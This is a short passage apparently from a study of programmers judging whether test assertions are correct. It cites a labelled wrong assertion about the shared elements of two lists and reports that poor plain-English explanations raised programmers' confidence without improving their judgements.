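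The programmers' task was easier in one respect than checking an intention, because they had a correct function to compare with. One of the wrong assertions concerned the shared elements of two lists. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it requires the result [1, 1] instead of [1]. Explanations in plain English did not improve the programmers' judgements overall, but poor explanations raised their average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.
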